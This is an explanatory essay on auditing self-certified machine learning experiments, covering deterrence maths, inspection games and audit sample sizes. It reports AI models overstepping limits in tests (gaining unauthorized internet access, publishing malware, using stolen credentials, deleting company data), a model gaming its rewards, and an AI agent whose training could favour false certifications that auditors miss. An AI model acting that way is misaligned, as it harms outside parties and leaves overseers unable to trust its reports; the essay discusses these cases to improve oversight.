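# Retrospective sampling audits of self-certified machine learning experiments

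## Self-certified experiments and what an audit checks afterwards

A retrospective sampling audit checks part of a body of work after that work has begun or ended. Tax offices audit returns this way. In machine learning, the audit would accompany a rule that lets researchers start certain experiments without asking permission. A researcher would sign a statement that the experiment meets a list of low-risk conditions and run it the same day. Some weeks later, an auditor might ask to compare the statement with what ran, though most researchers would not be contacted.

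Self-certification is attractive because it is fast. A large AI developer may start thousands of experiments in a quarter, many of them small variations on earlier ones, and a committee that had to approve every one would either delay the work or stop reading closely.

The signed statement is called a self-certification. A false certification is one that is wrong, whether the researcher lied, misunderstood a condition or reused an old configuration file without opening it. Whether a false certification should lead to a penalty is a separate question.

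Biologists in the United States can already start some experiments before anyone has approved them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, sorts work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that someone has spliced or built) into six classes. In the April 2024 version of the NIH Guidelines, four of the classes require approval before the experiment starts, and one is exempt. For the remaining class, the investigator only has to notify the institution's biosafety committee when the experiment starts. Middle Tennessee State University's summary, *Non-Exempt Experiments Summarized from the NIH Guidelines* (2026), places in this class, for example, the creation of genetically altered rodents that need only the lowest level of containment. The investigator determines whether an experiment belongs in this class, according to the University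 of South Carolina's list of investigators' duties, and also makes the initial risk assessment, which NIH describes as "ultimately a subjective process". The parallel with self-certified machine learning experiments does not extend to drawing a sample for a later check.

### What the researcher signs

A useful certification consists of factual statements that a machine has recorded independently, unlike "this experiment is low-risk", which an auditor can only agree or disagree with. Four such factual statements would fit much of the work at an AI developer.

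| Statement | Records that would test it | What those records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no internet access | Network logs for the job; the sandbox configuration in force during the run | Traffic that leaves through an internal service the job may use |
| The experiment uses no hazardous data | Storage access logs; checksums of the datasets, compared with a register of restricted data | Hazardous material in a dataset that nobody has registered |
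| The safeguards are on | Configuration of the servers running the model; logs of which filters ran on each request | A filter that ran with too lenient a threshold |
| The reward does not read the model's written reasoning | The version of the reward code that the job loaded; logged inputs to that code | Reasoning that reaches the reward code inside some other field |

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. Safeguards here are mainly classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited material. The last statement concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the score depends on that reasoning, training can teach a model to write only reasoning that looks good, and developers then lose one of their better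 ways to see what the model is doing.

Auditors would call the records in the middle column independent records, meaning evidence about an experiment that its researcher did not write. Without them, an audit mostly checks whether the researcher's statements agree with each other. For example, a researcher who wrongly believes that a sandbox is sealed will say so in the certification, the experiment notes and the reply to the auditor's email.

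Something close to this happened in 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, because an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. The models' instructions said they had no internet access. The people running those tests would presumably have signed the first statement in the table in good faith, and an auditor who checked it only against the instructions would have passed it. Network logs would have shown that it was false. Anthropic now wants the sandbox configuration verified before every cybersecurity evaluation, and has set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. A default block also makes auditing easier,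 because the auditor can review a short list of exceptions instead of a long list of connections.

The statement about reasoning can also be false through an honest mistake. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, and traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that its training environments shared. A researcher could have read every line of their own reward code and still signed a false certification. The auditor therefore needs the inputs that the reward code received during the run, as well as the code.

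"Safeguards on" is the vaguest of the four and needs the most drafting. Some experiments have good reason to run without safeguards, such as tests of how dangerous a model would be without them. Others run without them for worse reasons. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" at AI laboratories. A certification would have to name the filters and the model they apply to, because otherwise two careful people could disagree about whether it is true.

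Auditors would also have to check that the logs are complete before relying on them, because an experiment whose internet access was not logged looks the same to an auditor as one that never used the internet. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes access controls, logging and monitoring among the matters on which a company's internal auditors could give assurance.

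### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory starts 5,000 self-certified experiments a quarter, and 2% of the certifications, or 100, are false. Suppose also that auditors recognise 80% of the false certifications they examine and never mistake a true certification for a false one. Skipping review saves each experiment five working days of waiting. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

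Coverage is the share of self-certified experiments that auditors examine. Sensitivity is the chance that an auditor who examines a false certification recognises it as false, here 80%. Detection probability is the chance that the audit programme catches a given false certification. When auditors draw experiments by lot, it is the product of the other two:

detection probability = coverage × sensitivity

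At 5% coverage, the invented laboratory examines 250 experiments a quarter, and the probability of detecting any given false certification is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%. On average, five of the 250 audited experiments are falsely certified, and the auditors recognise four of them. The other 96 false certifications go unnoticed that quarter. At 100% coverage and the same sensitivity, auditors would catch 80 and still miss 20.

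The benefit is that 5,000 experiments each start five days sooner, which saves 25,000 working days of waiting. This is delay rather than lost labour, since researchers do other things while they wait, but avoiding it is the reason for having the scheme. It also tempts researchers to certify falsely, because a false certification saves the same five days for an experiment that should have gone to review.

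Auditors draw experiments from a list called the sampling frame, and an experiment missing from that list has a detection probability of zero, however many audits the laboratory runs. The list can omit whole areas of activity unintentionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concerns the platforms through which contractors supply human feedback on the company's models. Anthropic later wrote that its earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. A list compiled from the cluster's job records would be less likely to omit experiments than one compiled from the certifications that researchers remembered to file.

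Auditors can use risk-weighted selection, which means examining some experiments more often because a score or rule marks them as riskier. The detection probability then varies between experiments, so the 4% figure no longer describes any particular researcher's chances. A random floor is the part of the audit budget reserved for experiments drawn at random regardless of risk score, so that a low score never exempts an experiment from audit. If auditors find that one of a team's certifications is false, they check the team's earlier certifications in a look-back review.

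### Deterrence, measurement and repair

People often propose audits for different purposes, whether to deter false certification, measure how common it is, or find individual cases so that someone can repair them. The same 250 audits a quarter serve some of these purposes better than others.

Deterrence acts before the experiment starts, when the researcher is deciding whether to certify it. Because it depends on what researchers expect, it applies to all 5,000 experiments even though auditors open only 250. It is less effective against honest mistakes, because researchers don't consider the odds of being caught for an error they haven't noticed. The prospect of an audit may still lead them to check their configuration before signing.

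Audits can be used to measure what share of all certifications are false, whether 2% or 10%, and whether that share is rising. No single audit matters much to this estimate, but the auditors need to choose experiments at random. If they audit only experiments that look suspicious, the failure rate mostly shows how accurate their suspicions are and says little about the other experiments.

Repair means fixing a particular case, for example by closing the open connection, deleting the model that trained on forbidden data, or rerunning the experiment properly. A small random sample is a poor tool for this, since in the invented laboratory it leaves 96 of every 100 cases unrepaired. Repair reaches more cases when one finding leads to a shared cause, since a single faulty template may have caused dozens of false certifications by unconnected people.

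A recent proposal for AI laboratories draws on all of these purposes. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and question the people responsible, in something like a thesis defence, to establish whether any human understands work that AI systems largely carried out. They see the main function of the audits as detecting and responding to poor understanding. A failed audit would halt the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. They treat the incentive to understand one's own work as a secondary benefit, citing 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. They also want some audits chosen at random, either overall or within each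 part of the organisation, so that trends are meaningful.

Bodkin and colleagues would be testing a team's understanding rather than the truth of its safety declaration, and a team could pass one test and fail the other. Their selection rules carry over to these audits more easily than their oral examination, which shows what people know. To find out whether a job had internet access, an auditor would check the network log.

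### Harm that a later check cannot undo

An audit cannot undo harm that has already happened, so a laboratory should limit which experiments researchers may certify for themselves, even if it later audits every one.

The incidents at Anthropic show how quickly harm can occur. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download most shared Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. An auditor arriving the following week could usefully have established what went wrong, notified the victims and prevented a repetition, but the data would already have been taken.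 Anthropic did not find the transcripts of a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

Self-certification therefore suits only experiments where the laboratory, and anyone outside it who might be affected, could bear or reverse the worst outcome if the certification were false. Testing a model's ability to break into computers may be safe inside a sealed sandbox, but if the statement "no internet access" is wrong, people outside the laboratory could be harmed. Someone needs to check the sandbox before an experiment like that starts. A small text classifier trained on public data could have an open internet connection all week without doing harm.

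Training errors can often be reversed for a while. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved copy. A developer could also roll back a run that had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, losing the computing time. Rolling back fixes less once the model has reached users or produced training data for other models, so an audit is more useful before those steps than after them.

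Similarly, the NIH Guidelines require prior approval for the higher-risk classes of experiment, regardless of how dangerous the investigator thinks they are. At 5% coverage, the hypothetical laboratory's audit will miss about 96 false certifications every quarter, so the laboratory should allow self-certification only for kinds of experiment where it could accept that many misses.

### What AI developers have disclosed

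Little is publicly known about schemes of exactly this kind at AI developers. The closest published parallel is Meta's process for assessing product changes. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire, in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, and verifies before launch that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no human has assessed, but the article does not give an audit rate.

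Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger explained that the company judged product teams partly on how quickly they launched, and that most team members were not privacy experts. Researchers with a deadline are in much the same position. Meta's later account is more positive. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), the company's chief privacy officer for products, writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, that AI makes the first pass in most cases, and that experts double-check for accuracy. Protti does not say what share of decisions the experts re-examine or how often they overturn one.

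Anthropic has disclosed that, before the July incidents, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. This was retrospective sampling of model behaviour, with no signed declaration from a researcher to compare it against. Disclosures since September 2026 include the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues but no clear example of a working scheme. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have one for their own staff without having announced it.

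Evidence on how sampled audits perform comes from tax, finance, housing and research ethics. People who sign declarations in those fields often stand to gain money, while a researcher gains a few days by self-certifying. What they declare also usually changes more slowly than a training run. The findings are therefore only analogies for an AI laboratory, and their exact percentages should not be expected to hold there.

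## How likely detection must be to deter a false certification

A researcher at the hypothetical laboratory who certifies falsely starts work five days sooner, and at 5% coverage the auditors have a 4% chance of finding out. Whether that chance deters anyone depends on what the laboratory does to researchers who are caught. Economists have a standard way of weighing the chance of being caught together with the penalty, which comes from the study of crime.

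Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending their time some other way. If an offence brings an income Y, and courts convict with probability p and impose a penalty worth f, the offender's expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much the person values each outcome. For somebody who cares only about the average outcome, the expression shrinks to Y − pf, and the offence pays whenever it adds more than pf to what the person would otherwise have earned.

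In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo put a taxpayer in the offender's place. Their taxpayer decides how much income to hide, saves the tax on it if nobody checks, and otherwise pays a penalty in proportion to the hidden amount. Hiding some income pays if the detection probability times the penalty rate is below the tax rate. *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of this work, also takes up the decision whether to evade at all. That is the only decision a self-certification involves, since the signed statement is either true or false. The condition for deterring a false one is therefore short:

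detection probability × penalty > gain

Both the gain from a false certification and the penalty for it can be measured in working days. Suppose that a researcher whose certification turns out to be false loses the right to self-certify for a quarter. Someone who would have self-certified eight experiments in that quarter must instead wait five days for each, a penalty of 40 working days. Deterring a false certification that saves five days then requires a detection probability above 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. If auditors recognise 80% of the false certifications they examine, this requires coverage of 0.125 ÷ 0.80, about 16%, or some 780 audits a quarter. At 5% coverage, or 250 audits, the expected penalty is only 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 days, which leaves an expected net gain of 3.4 days from a false certification.

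The same sum for other penalties and sensitivities gives these break-even points:

| Penalty (working days) | Detection probability needed | Coverage at 80% sensitivity | Coverage at 50% sensitivity | Coverage at 25% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% | impossible |
| 20 | 25% | 31.3% | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 15.6% | 25% | 50% |
| 80 | 6.3% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5% | 10% |

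If records missing from the logs cut the auditors' sensitivity from 80% to 50%, the laboratory needs 1,250 audits a quarter, rather than 780, for the same deterrence. With 25% sensitivity and a ten-day penalty, even auditing every experiment would not be enough to deter false certification.

The 40 days depend on how much the researcher uses the scheme. Someone who would self-certify only two experiments a quarter loses ten days, and deterring that person takes a 50% detection probability. For someone with 30 experiments, a little over 3% would do. In general, a person who stands to lose self-certification for the next n experiments needs odds of detection above 1 in n, however long a review takes, because slower reviews raise the gain and the penalty together. A laboratory could even this out by suspending people for a fixed number of experiments instead of a fixed time. (People who can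 wait for several reviews at once lose less than the full sum, so 40 days is on the high side.)

The gain from a false certification also varies, and five days is near the low end. If reviewers would have demanded three more weeks of work on safeguards, a false certification saves 20 days, and deterring it with a 40-day penalty requires a 50% chance of detection. If they would have refused the experiment, it saves the whole project. The temptation is therefore greatest for the experiments that most needed a review. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports a similar pattern in models of arms control, where violations are concentrated where they are most profitable and inspectors need to put more effort there.

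Repetition weakens the threat further if the laboratory imposes only one suspension however many false certifications it finds. Someone who falsely certifies eight experiments in a quarter gains 40 days. If each has a 12.5% chance of detection, the chance that auditors catch at least one is 1 − 0.875⁸, or 66%, so the expected penalty is only 26 days. Allingham and Sandmo considered audits that also uncover past evasion, which in effect increases the penalty. A look-back review does the same if the laboratory adds a suspension for each false certification it finds. If the review recognises 80% of the person's other false certifications, the expected penalty for the eight rises to about 176 days.

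### Large penalties and small odds

For a researcher who cares about averages, only the product of the detection probability and the penalty matters, so auditing very little and punishing very hard looks like the least expensive policy. Becker made this argument for society as a whole. Police and courts cost money, so lowering the probability of conviction and raising the penalty proportionately saves resources without changing the expected punishment. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) repeat a joke that this reasoning leads to a recommendation of "hanging with probability zero".

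The trade between the odds of punishment and its severity depends on attitudes to risk. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the odds, while people who like risk respond more to the odds. People with experience of the courts often hold that certainty deters better than severity, which Becker noted would imply, in his model, that offenders like risk. It could equally mean that people give little thought to remote penalties of any size, which is perhaps the likelier explanation for a researcher facing a deadline.

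An employer also has few penalties available. A laboratory can withdraw privileges, withhold a bonus or dismiss someone, and dismissal may do little harm to a researcher with offers from competitors. Managers may also be reluctant to use these penalties. Becker suggested that judges and juries could be unwilling to convict, and a manager who has to dismiss a good engineer over one wrongly checked box will probably hesitate too. If managers impose a 200-day penalty in only one case in five, its deterrent value falls back to 40 days.

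### An auditor who decides afterwards

The analysis so far treats coverage as a fixed number that researchers take into account but cannot affect. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called treating a rational opponent's behavior as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The police may well respond to the amount of speeding, unlike rain, which does not respond to the number of umbrellas.

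Auditors respond too, since a team that has opened 800 certifications and found nothing will have trouble defending its budget. Suppose that auditors decide how many certifications to open only after researchers have signed them. An audit takes one day of an auditor's time and has an 80% chance of detecting a false certification, and each one found is worth 62.5 auditor days to the laboratory. If 2% of certifications are false, the average benefit of an audit is 0.02 × 0.80 × 62.5 = 1 day, which equals the time it takes. It is therefore worth auditing every certification if more than 2% are false, and none if fewer are.

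Researchers meanwhile find false certification worthwhile when coverage is below 15.6%, assuming the 40-day penalty. Suppose that coverage is higher than that and everyone certifies truthfully. The auditors then find nothing and cut back, and once coverage has dropped far enough, false certifications return. The situation settles only where coverage is 15.6% and 2% of certifications are false. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In general:

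coverage = gain ÷ (sensitivity × penalty)

false share = cost of an audit ÷ (sensitivity × value of finding a false certification)

If the laboratory doubles the penalty to 80 days, half as much coverage is enough to deter researchers, so the auditors can cut their audits from about 780 a quarter to about 390. Lower spending on audits is the laboratory's only gain. The false share stays at 2%, because the auditors' calculation doesn't include the penalty. There are still 100 false certifications a quarter, and the auditors now catch six of them instead of 12 or 13.

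The result depends on who benefits from the penalty. Graetz and colleagues modelled the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as an agency that tries to maximise revenue, including fines. Taxpayers in their model have either high or low incomes, and the IRS decides how many reports of low income to audit. To apply their formula to invented numbers, suppose that half of all taxpayers have high incomes and would lie if it paid, that lying saves $1,000 and that an audit costs $300. If taxpayers care only about their average payoff, a $500 fine leads 25% of high earners to report a low income, and the IRS audits two-thirds of low-income reports. With a $1,500 fine, 14% of high earners lie and the IRS audits 40% of low-income reports. Lying falls because a larger fine makes each successful audit more profitable, so it takes fewer liars to make auditing worthwhile.

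Avenhaus found the same for ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, the inspector collects no fines. Inspections there sometimes raise a false alarm, which harms both the inspector and the inspected state, and the equilibrium rate of violation depends on the inspector's losses and the test's error rates but not on the sanction for the violator.

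An AI laboratory resembles the arms-control case. Suspending a researcher brings the auditors no income and slows the laboratory's own work. Becker distinguished fines, which transfer money, from punishments such as prison, which impose a loss on the rest of society. If the auditors count the lost research against the benefit of finding a false certification, they gain less from each one they find, and a heavier penalty could even raise the share of certifications that are false.

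Scholars have disputed how widely the paradox applies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that it holds only in some cases. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines it with evolutionary game theory, in which behaviour spreads through a population according to how successful it is, without anyone calculating an equilibrium. The textbook version assumes more calculation than a laboratory would do. Few audit teams recompute the value of their work every quarter, and many have an annual budget. A slow decline in auditing after several clean quarters is a more realistic danger than a precise 2%.

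The model also implies that honest mistakes leave less room for deliberate false certifications. Graetz and colleagues found that a larger share of calculating taxpayers left total evasion unchanged, because each of them evaded less. Similarly, if honest mistakes account for 1.5 points of the laboratory's 2%, auditing becomes worthwhile once deliberate false certifications add another half a point. If mistakes alone exceed 2%, auditing is always worthwhile, and with enough staff the auditors would deter all deliberate false certifications. Better training could then cause some to return by reducing mistakes, but only if the auditors cut back as they found fewer false certifications.

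### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The equilibrium changes if the auditors commit to an audit rate in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes an inspector who becomes the leader in the game by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The researcher then faces a fixed rate, so the simple condition applies again.

Commitment need not require more audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the inspector should commit to the same inspection probability as in the game without commitment. At that probability the other side is indifferent between obeying and violating, so even a slight increase makes obeying the better choice. At the invented laboratory, a binding rate just above 15.6% still means about 780 audits a quarter. Researchers who weigh the risk of detection stop certifying falsely, and what remains of the 2% is honest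 mistakes.

But the auditors then have 780 experiments to check and little to find. Graetz and colleagues left announced policies out of their model for this reason. Once the tax returns were in, the IRS would have an incentive to depart from its announcement, and taxpayers who foresaw this would ignore such "empty threats".

To make the threat real, a laboratory could set aside the auditors' time before the quarter begins and give research managers no say over it. Von Stengel's inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. The laboratory could close the list of certifications, number them, and draw the sample using the digits of the next public lottery, so that anyone could repeat the draw. It would also have to publish how many of the selected audits the auditors finished, because selecting 780 experiments but checking only 200 amounts to 4% coverage.

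In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the other side obeys while any inspections remain and starts violating after the last one. An auditor who checked experiments as they came in and used up the quarter's budget by week ten would leave three weeks in which anyone keeping count could certify falsely at no risk. Retrospective audits can avoid this by drawing the sample after the quarter has closed.

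Even a sufficient rate of checks deters poorly if people can anticipate them. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although the frequency of checks was roughly what Avenhaus's model recommends. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. Researchers would likewise learn to anticipate audits if the auditors always started with the largest jobs.

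The laboratory should also promise an audit rate rather than a fixed number of audits. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) shows that several equilibria can arise when an enforcer fixes its resources in advance and cannot expand them. If the laboratory funds 780 audits and researchers move work out of formal review until there are 8,000 certifications a quarter, coverage falls to just under 10% and the detection probability to 7.8%. Everyone facing the 40-day penalty then expects to gain from certifying falsely, which leads to still more certifications. Following up on false certifications also takes staff, who may have to be moved from audits.

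A binding audit rate wastes some effort that a flexible one would save. *Commitment versus Flexibility* argues that a strict, uniform pollution policy deters polluters but involves too much enforcement, whereas an agency that decides case by case can match its effort to the size of the spill. A laboratory that audited 16% of all experiments would spend much of its auditors' time on small classifiers trained on public data. It could announce different rates for different kinds of experiment, as long as it fixed them all before researchers signed their certifications.

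### Past offenders and a group under closer watch

If the laboratory will not go beyond a ten-day penalty, the necessary coverage in the table is 62.5%, or 3,125 audits a quarter, which few laboratories would pay for. Environmental regulators have long faced this problem. *Regulatory dealing* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply a significant part of the time.

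In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation that can also be used as an inspection scheme. The regulator divides firms into two groups, inspecting the ordinary group rarely and the target group often. A firm caught in violation moves into the target group and has a chance to move back after a clean inspection. The prospect of returning to the ordinary group gives firms a reason to comply, even where the regulator cannot raise the fine.

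Suppose a researcher would certify falsely whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty. Audit coverage is 5% in the ordinary group and 40% in the target group, so at 80% sensitivity the detection probabilities are 4% and 32%. With a ten-day penalty, the expected penalties are 0.4 and 3.2 days. Both are below the five-day gain, so neither rate would deter the researcher by itself. Now suppose the laboratory releases people from the target group only after an audit finds nothing wrong, and then only one time in ten.

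In the ordinary group this researcher still certifies falsely, at an average profit of 4.6 days an experiment. In the target group, a truthful certification gives a 4% chance of release (40% × one in ten), while a false one gives only 0.8%, because the auditors must first miss it. Release is worth about 57.5 days, which is a profit of 4.6 days an experiment over about 12.5 experiments, the average time before the auditors catch the researcher again or would have granted release anyway. Certifying falsely lowers the chance of release by 3.2 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.84 days. With the expected penalty of 3.2 days, the total expected loss is 5.04 days, slightly more than the five days gained by certifying falsely, so the researcher certifies truthfully.

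On average, the researcher spends 25 experiments in the ordinary group before the auditors catch a false certification, and another 25 in the target group before leaving it. Half of the certifications are therefore truthful, and the average coverage is 22.5%. If that coverage were spread evenly, the expected penalty would be 1.8 days, which would deter nobody.

Having half the certifications true is a large improvement on none, but the other half are still false. That may be tolerable for a river that can absorb some pollution, but it would be a bad result for experiments where a single false statement about internet access could hurt outsiders. The example also works only for someone who expects to run 50 or more experiments and cares about the later ones. Applying the rule to whole teams would help, since a team runs 50 experiments much sooner than one person.

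*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) had laboratory participants move between two such groups, with different inspection probabilities and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicted, which Cason and Gangadharan explain with a simple model of limited rationality. An AI developer should therefore leave a good margin above any break-even rate. The 5.04 days in the example would be far too close to five.

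Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version of targeting that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random, and they leave only when an inspection finds them in compliance. Researchers might well resent being chosen at random for closer scrutiny when they have done nothing wrong, but a laboratory could present it as a turn that every team takes and that ends after one clean audit.

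### Smaller penalties for people who report themselves

Most false certifications escape a sample (seven in eight at 12.5% detection), and the researchers responsible may be the only people who could point them out. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how an enforcer can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence. It imposes a guaranteed penalty on people who come forward, equal to or just below the expected penalty for staying silent, so the expected penalty for committing an offence stays about the same. The enforcer doesn't have to spend money finding those who report themselves, and they no longer risk a much larger penalty.

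At the invented laboratory, a researcher who stays silent about a false certification has a 12.5% chance of losing 40 days, an expected loss of five days, so the penalty for reporting it should be just under five days. A researcher who certified falsely to save five days and then reported it would gain about nothing. The laboratory could impose this penalty by making the researcher's next experiment wait for an ordinary review.

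With only 250 audits a quarter, the expected penalty for staying silent about a false certification is 1.6 days, and no one who calculates this would confess if the penalty for confessing were higher. Removing the penalty for confessing would bring in more reports, but it would also let people certify falsely, gain the five days, and then confess without penalty.

The offer of a five-day penalty for confessing has to expire before the laboratory announces the sample. If researchers can still accept it after learning that the auditors have selected their experiment, they will wait to find out. Their expected penalty is then 15.6% × 5, or about 0.8 days, which is too little to deter them. After the announcement, a researcher whose falsely certified experiment was selected faces an 80% chance of losing 40 days, an average of 32, so the laboratory could still offer a penalty a little below 32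 days for an immediate confession.

A researcher who discovers their own honest mistake never set out to gain anything. A penalty of even a few days may be enough to stop them from reporting it, and the laboratory then loses the chance to fix it. Waiving the penalty for mistakes is sensible if an independent record can support the explanation, for example by showing that the researcher copied a shared template with the wrong setting.

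### Misjudged odds, honest mistakes and AI agents

These calculations use the true detection probability, but researchers act on what they believe it to be. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% when it is really 12.5% sees an expected penalty of two days and certifies falsely. Experience may correct such mistaken beliefs or create them. At 16% coverage, about 25% of people who self-certify eight experiments in a quarter would see no audits that quarter. At 5% coverage, two-thirds would see none, and many of them would conclude that nobody checks. Announcing the rate should help, but only field experiments can show how much people respond to an announcement.

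False alarms also reduce deterrence, because researchers have less to gain from telling the truth if they may be penalized anyway. Avenhaus includes this effect in the arms-control model. If auditors wrongly condemn 5% of the true certifications they examine and impose the same 40-day penalty, deterrence depends on the difference between the 80% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate, and the necessary coverage rises from 15.6% to 16.7%. At a 20% false-alarm rate, it rises to 20.8%. Careful researchers would also send harmless experiments to formal review to protect themselves, which defeats the purpose of self-certification.

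The threat of a penalty cannot deter a mistake that the researcher has not noticed, but it can give the researcher more reason to check. Suppose that checking the configuration before signing cuts the chance of a mistaken certification from 2% to 0.5%. With 12.5% detection and a 40-day penalty, the check saves an expected 0.015 × 0.125 × 40 = 0.075 days, or 36 minutes of an eight-hour day. A researcher who thinks only of the penalty would do a half-hour check but skip an hour-long one. The audit rate that is just high enough to deter a liar therefore gives a careless researcher only a weak reason to check. A tool that ran the check in a minute would probably help more than doubling the number of audits would.

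An AI agent that sets up experiments and fills in the form may have nothing to lose. It has no bonus or career, and a suspension matters to it only if its training or instructions make it matter. If the penalty is worth zero to the agent, no detection probability satisfies the condition, even at 100% coverage. The laboratory could make a person sign for the agent and bear the penalty. Like the careless researcher, that person would then have to decide how long to spend checking someone else's work.

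Developers could also use audit findings to train the agent. If training rewards finished experiments and penalises detected false certifications, the same deterrence condition applies, with gains and losses measured in reward instead of working days. If the detection probability is too low, training would reinforce false certification. This training could also favour false statements that auditors fail to recognise. Developers can avoid that risk by correcting the agent's instructions or having software fill in the form directly from the logs.

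Audits may nevertheless find an agent's errors more easily than a person's, because an agent can repeat the same error many times. If one faulty instruction produces 100 false certifications in a quarter, even 5% coverage gives the auditors about a 98% chance of catching at least one. The laboratory can then trace the rest and correct the instruction, even if the risk of detection does not deter the agent.

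## How many experiments to audit, and what the result shows

With 250 audits a quarter, the invented laboratory will probably miss any particular false certification, but it will almost certainly find at least one of the 100. The number of audits a laboratory needs therefore depends on whether it wants to catch particular false certifications or to learn about the whole list.

### What a clean sample shows

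When auditors open a randomly chosen experiment, their chance of finding a false certification is the false share times their sensitivity. If 1% of certifications are false and sensitivity is 80%, that chance is 0.8%, so 99.2% of audits find nothing. The chance that n audits in a row find nothing is 0.992ⁿ, and in general:

chance of at least one finding = 1 − (1 − false share × sensitivity)ⁿ

To turn this into a sample size, the laboratory chooses the false share it wants to rule out and how confident it wants to be, then solves for n:

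n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − false share × sensitivity)

If auditors recognise 80% of the false certifications they examine, they need 373 audits with no findings to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of certifications are false. They would need 299 if they recognised every false certification. A good shortcut for 95% confidence is to divide 3 by the product of the false share and the sensitivity, which here gives 3 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 375.

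| False share to rule out | Clean audits at 100% sensitivity | At 80% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 | 1,197 |

"95% confidence" describes how the method performs over many samples. If 1% or more of the certifications were false, 373 audits would find at least one false certification at least 95% of the time. The probability that this quarter's rate is below 1% also depends on what the laboratory knew beforehand. After a clean sample, a team with a long record of truthful certifications deserves more trust than a team with a poor record.

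If the invented laboratory's usual 250 audits all came back clean, they would rule out a share of false certifications above about 1.5%, but there could still be about 74 of them. No sample can prove that there are none. Veterinary officials face the same limit when they declare a herd free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal. Even if the auditors opened all 5,000 experiments, they would have a 20% chance of missing a false certification if there were only one.

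A rule that accepts only a clean sample also fails many good laboratories. Suppose that only 0.5% of a laboratory's certifications are false, half the limit. It would then have a 22% chance of getting through 373 audits without a finding. The auditors could allow one finding, but they would need 592 audits to keep 95% confidence, and the laboratory would still pass only 31% of the time. Reliably showing that a rate is below 1% takes many more audits than this unless the rate is far below 1%.

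### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The formula contains no term for the length of the list. It treats each audit as an independent draw, which is nearly true when the sample is a small part of the list. When the sample is a large part, each truthful certification that the auditors set aside makes the remaining false ones easier to find, and slightly fewer audits will do. Statisticians call the adjustment a finite-population correction. If a list of N experiments contains D false certifications, the number of clean audits needed is approximately

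n = (N ÷ sensitivity) × (1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/D))

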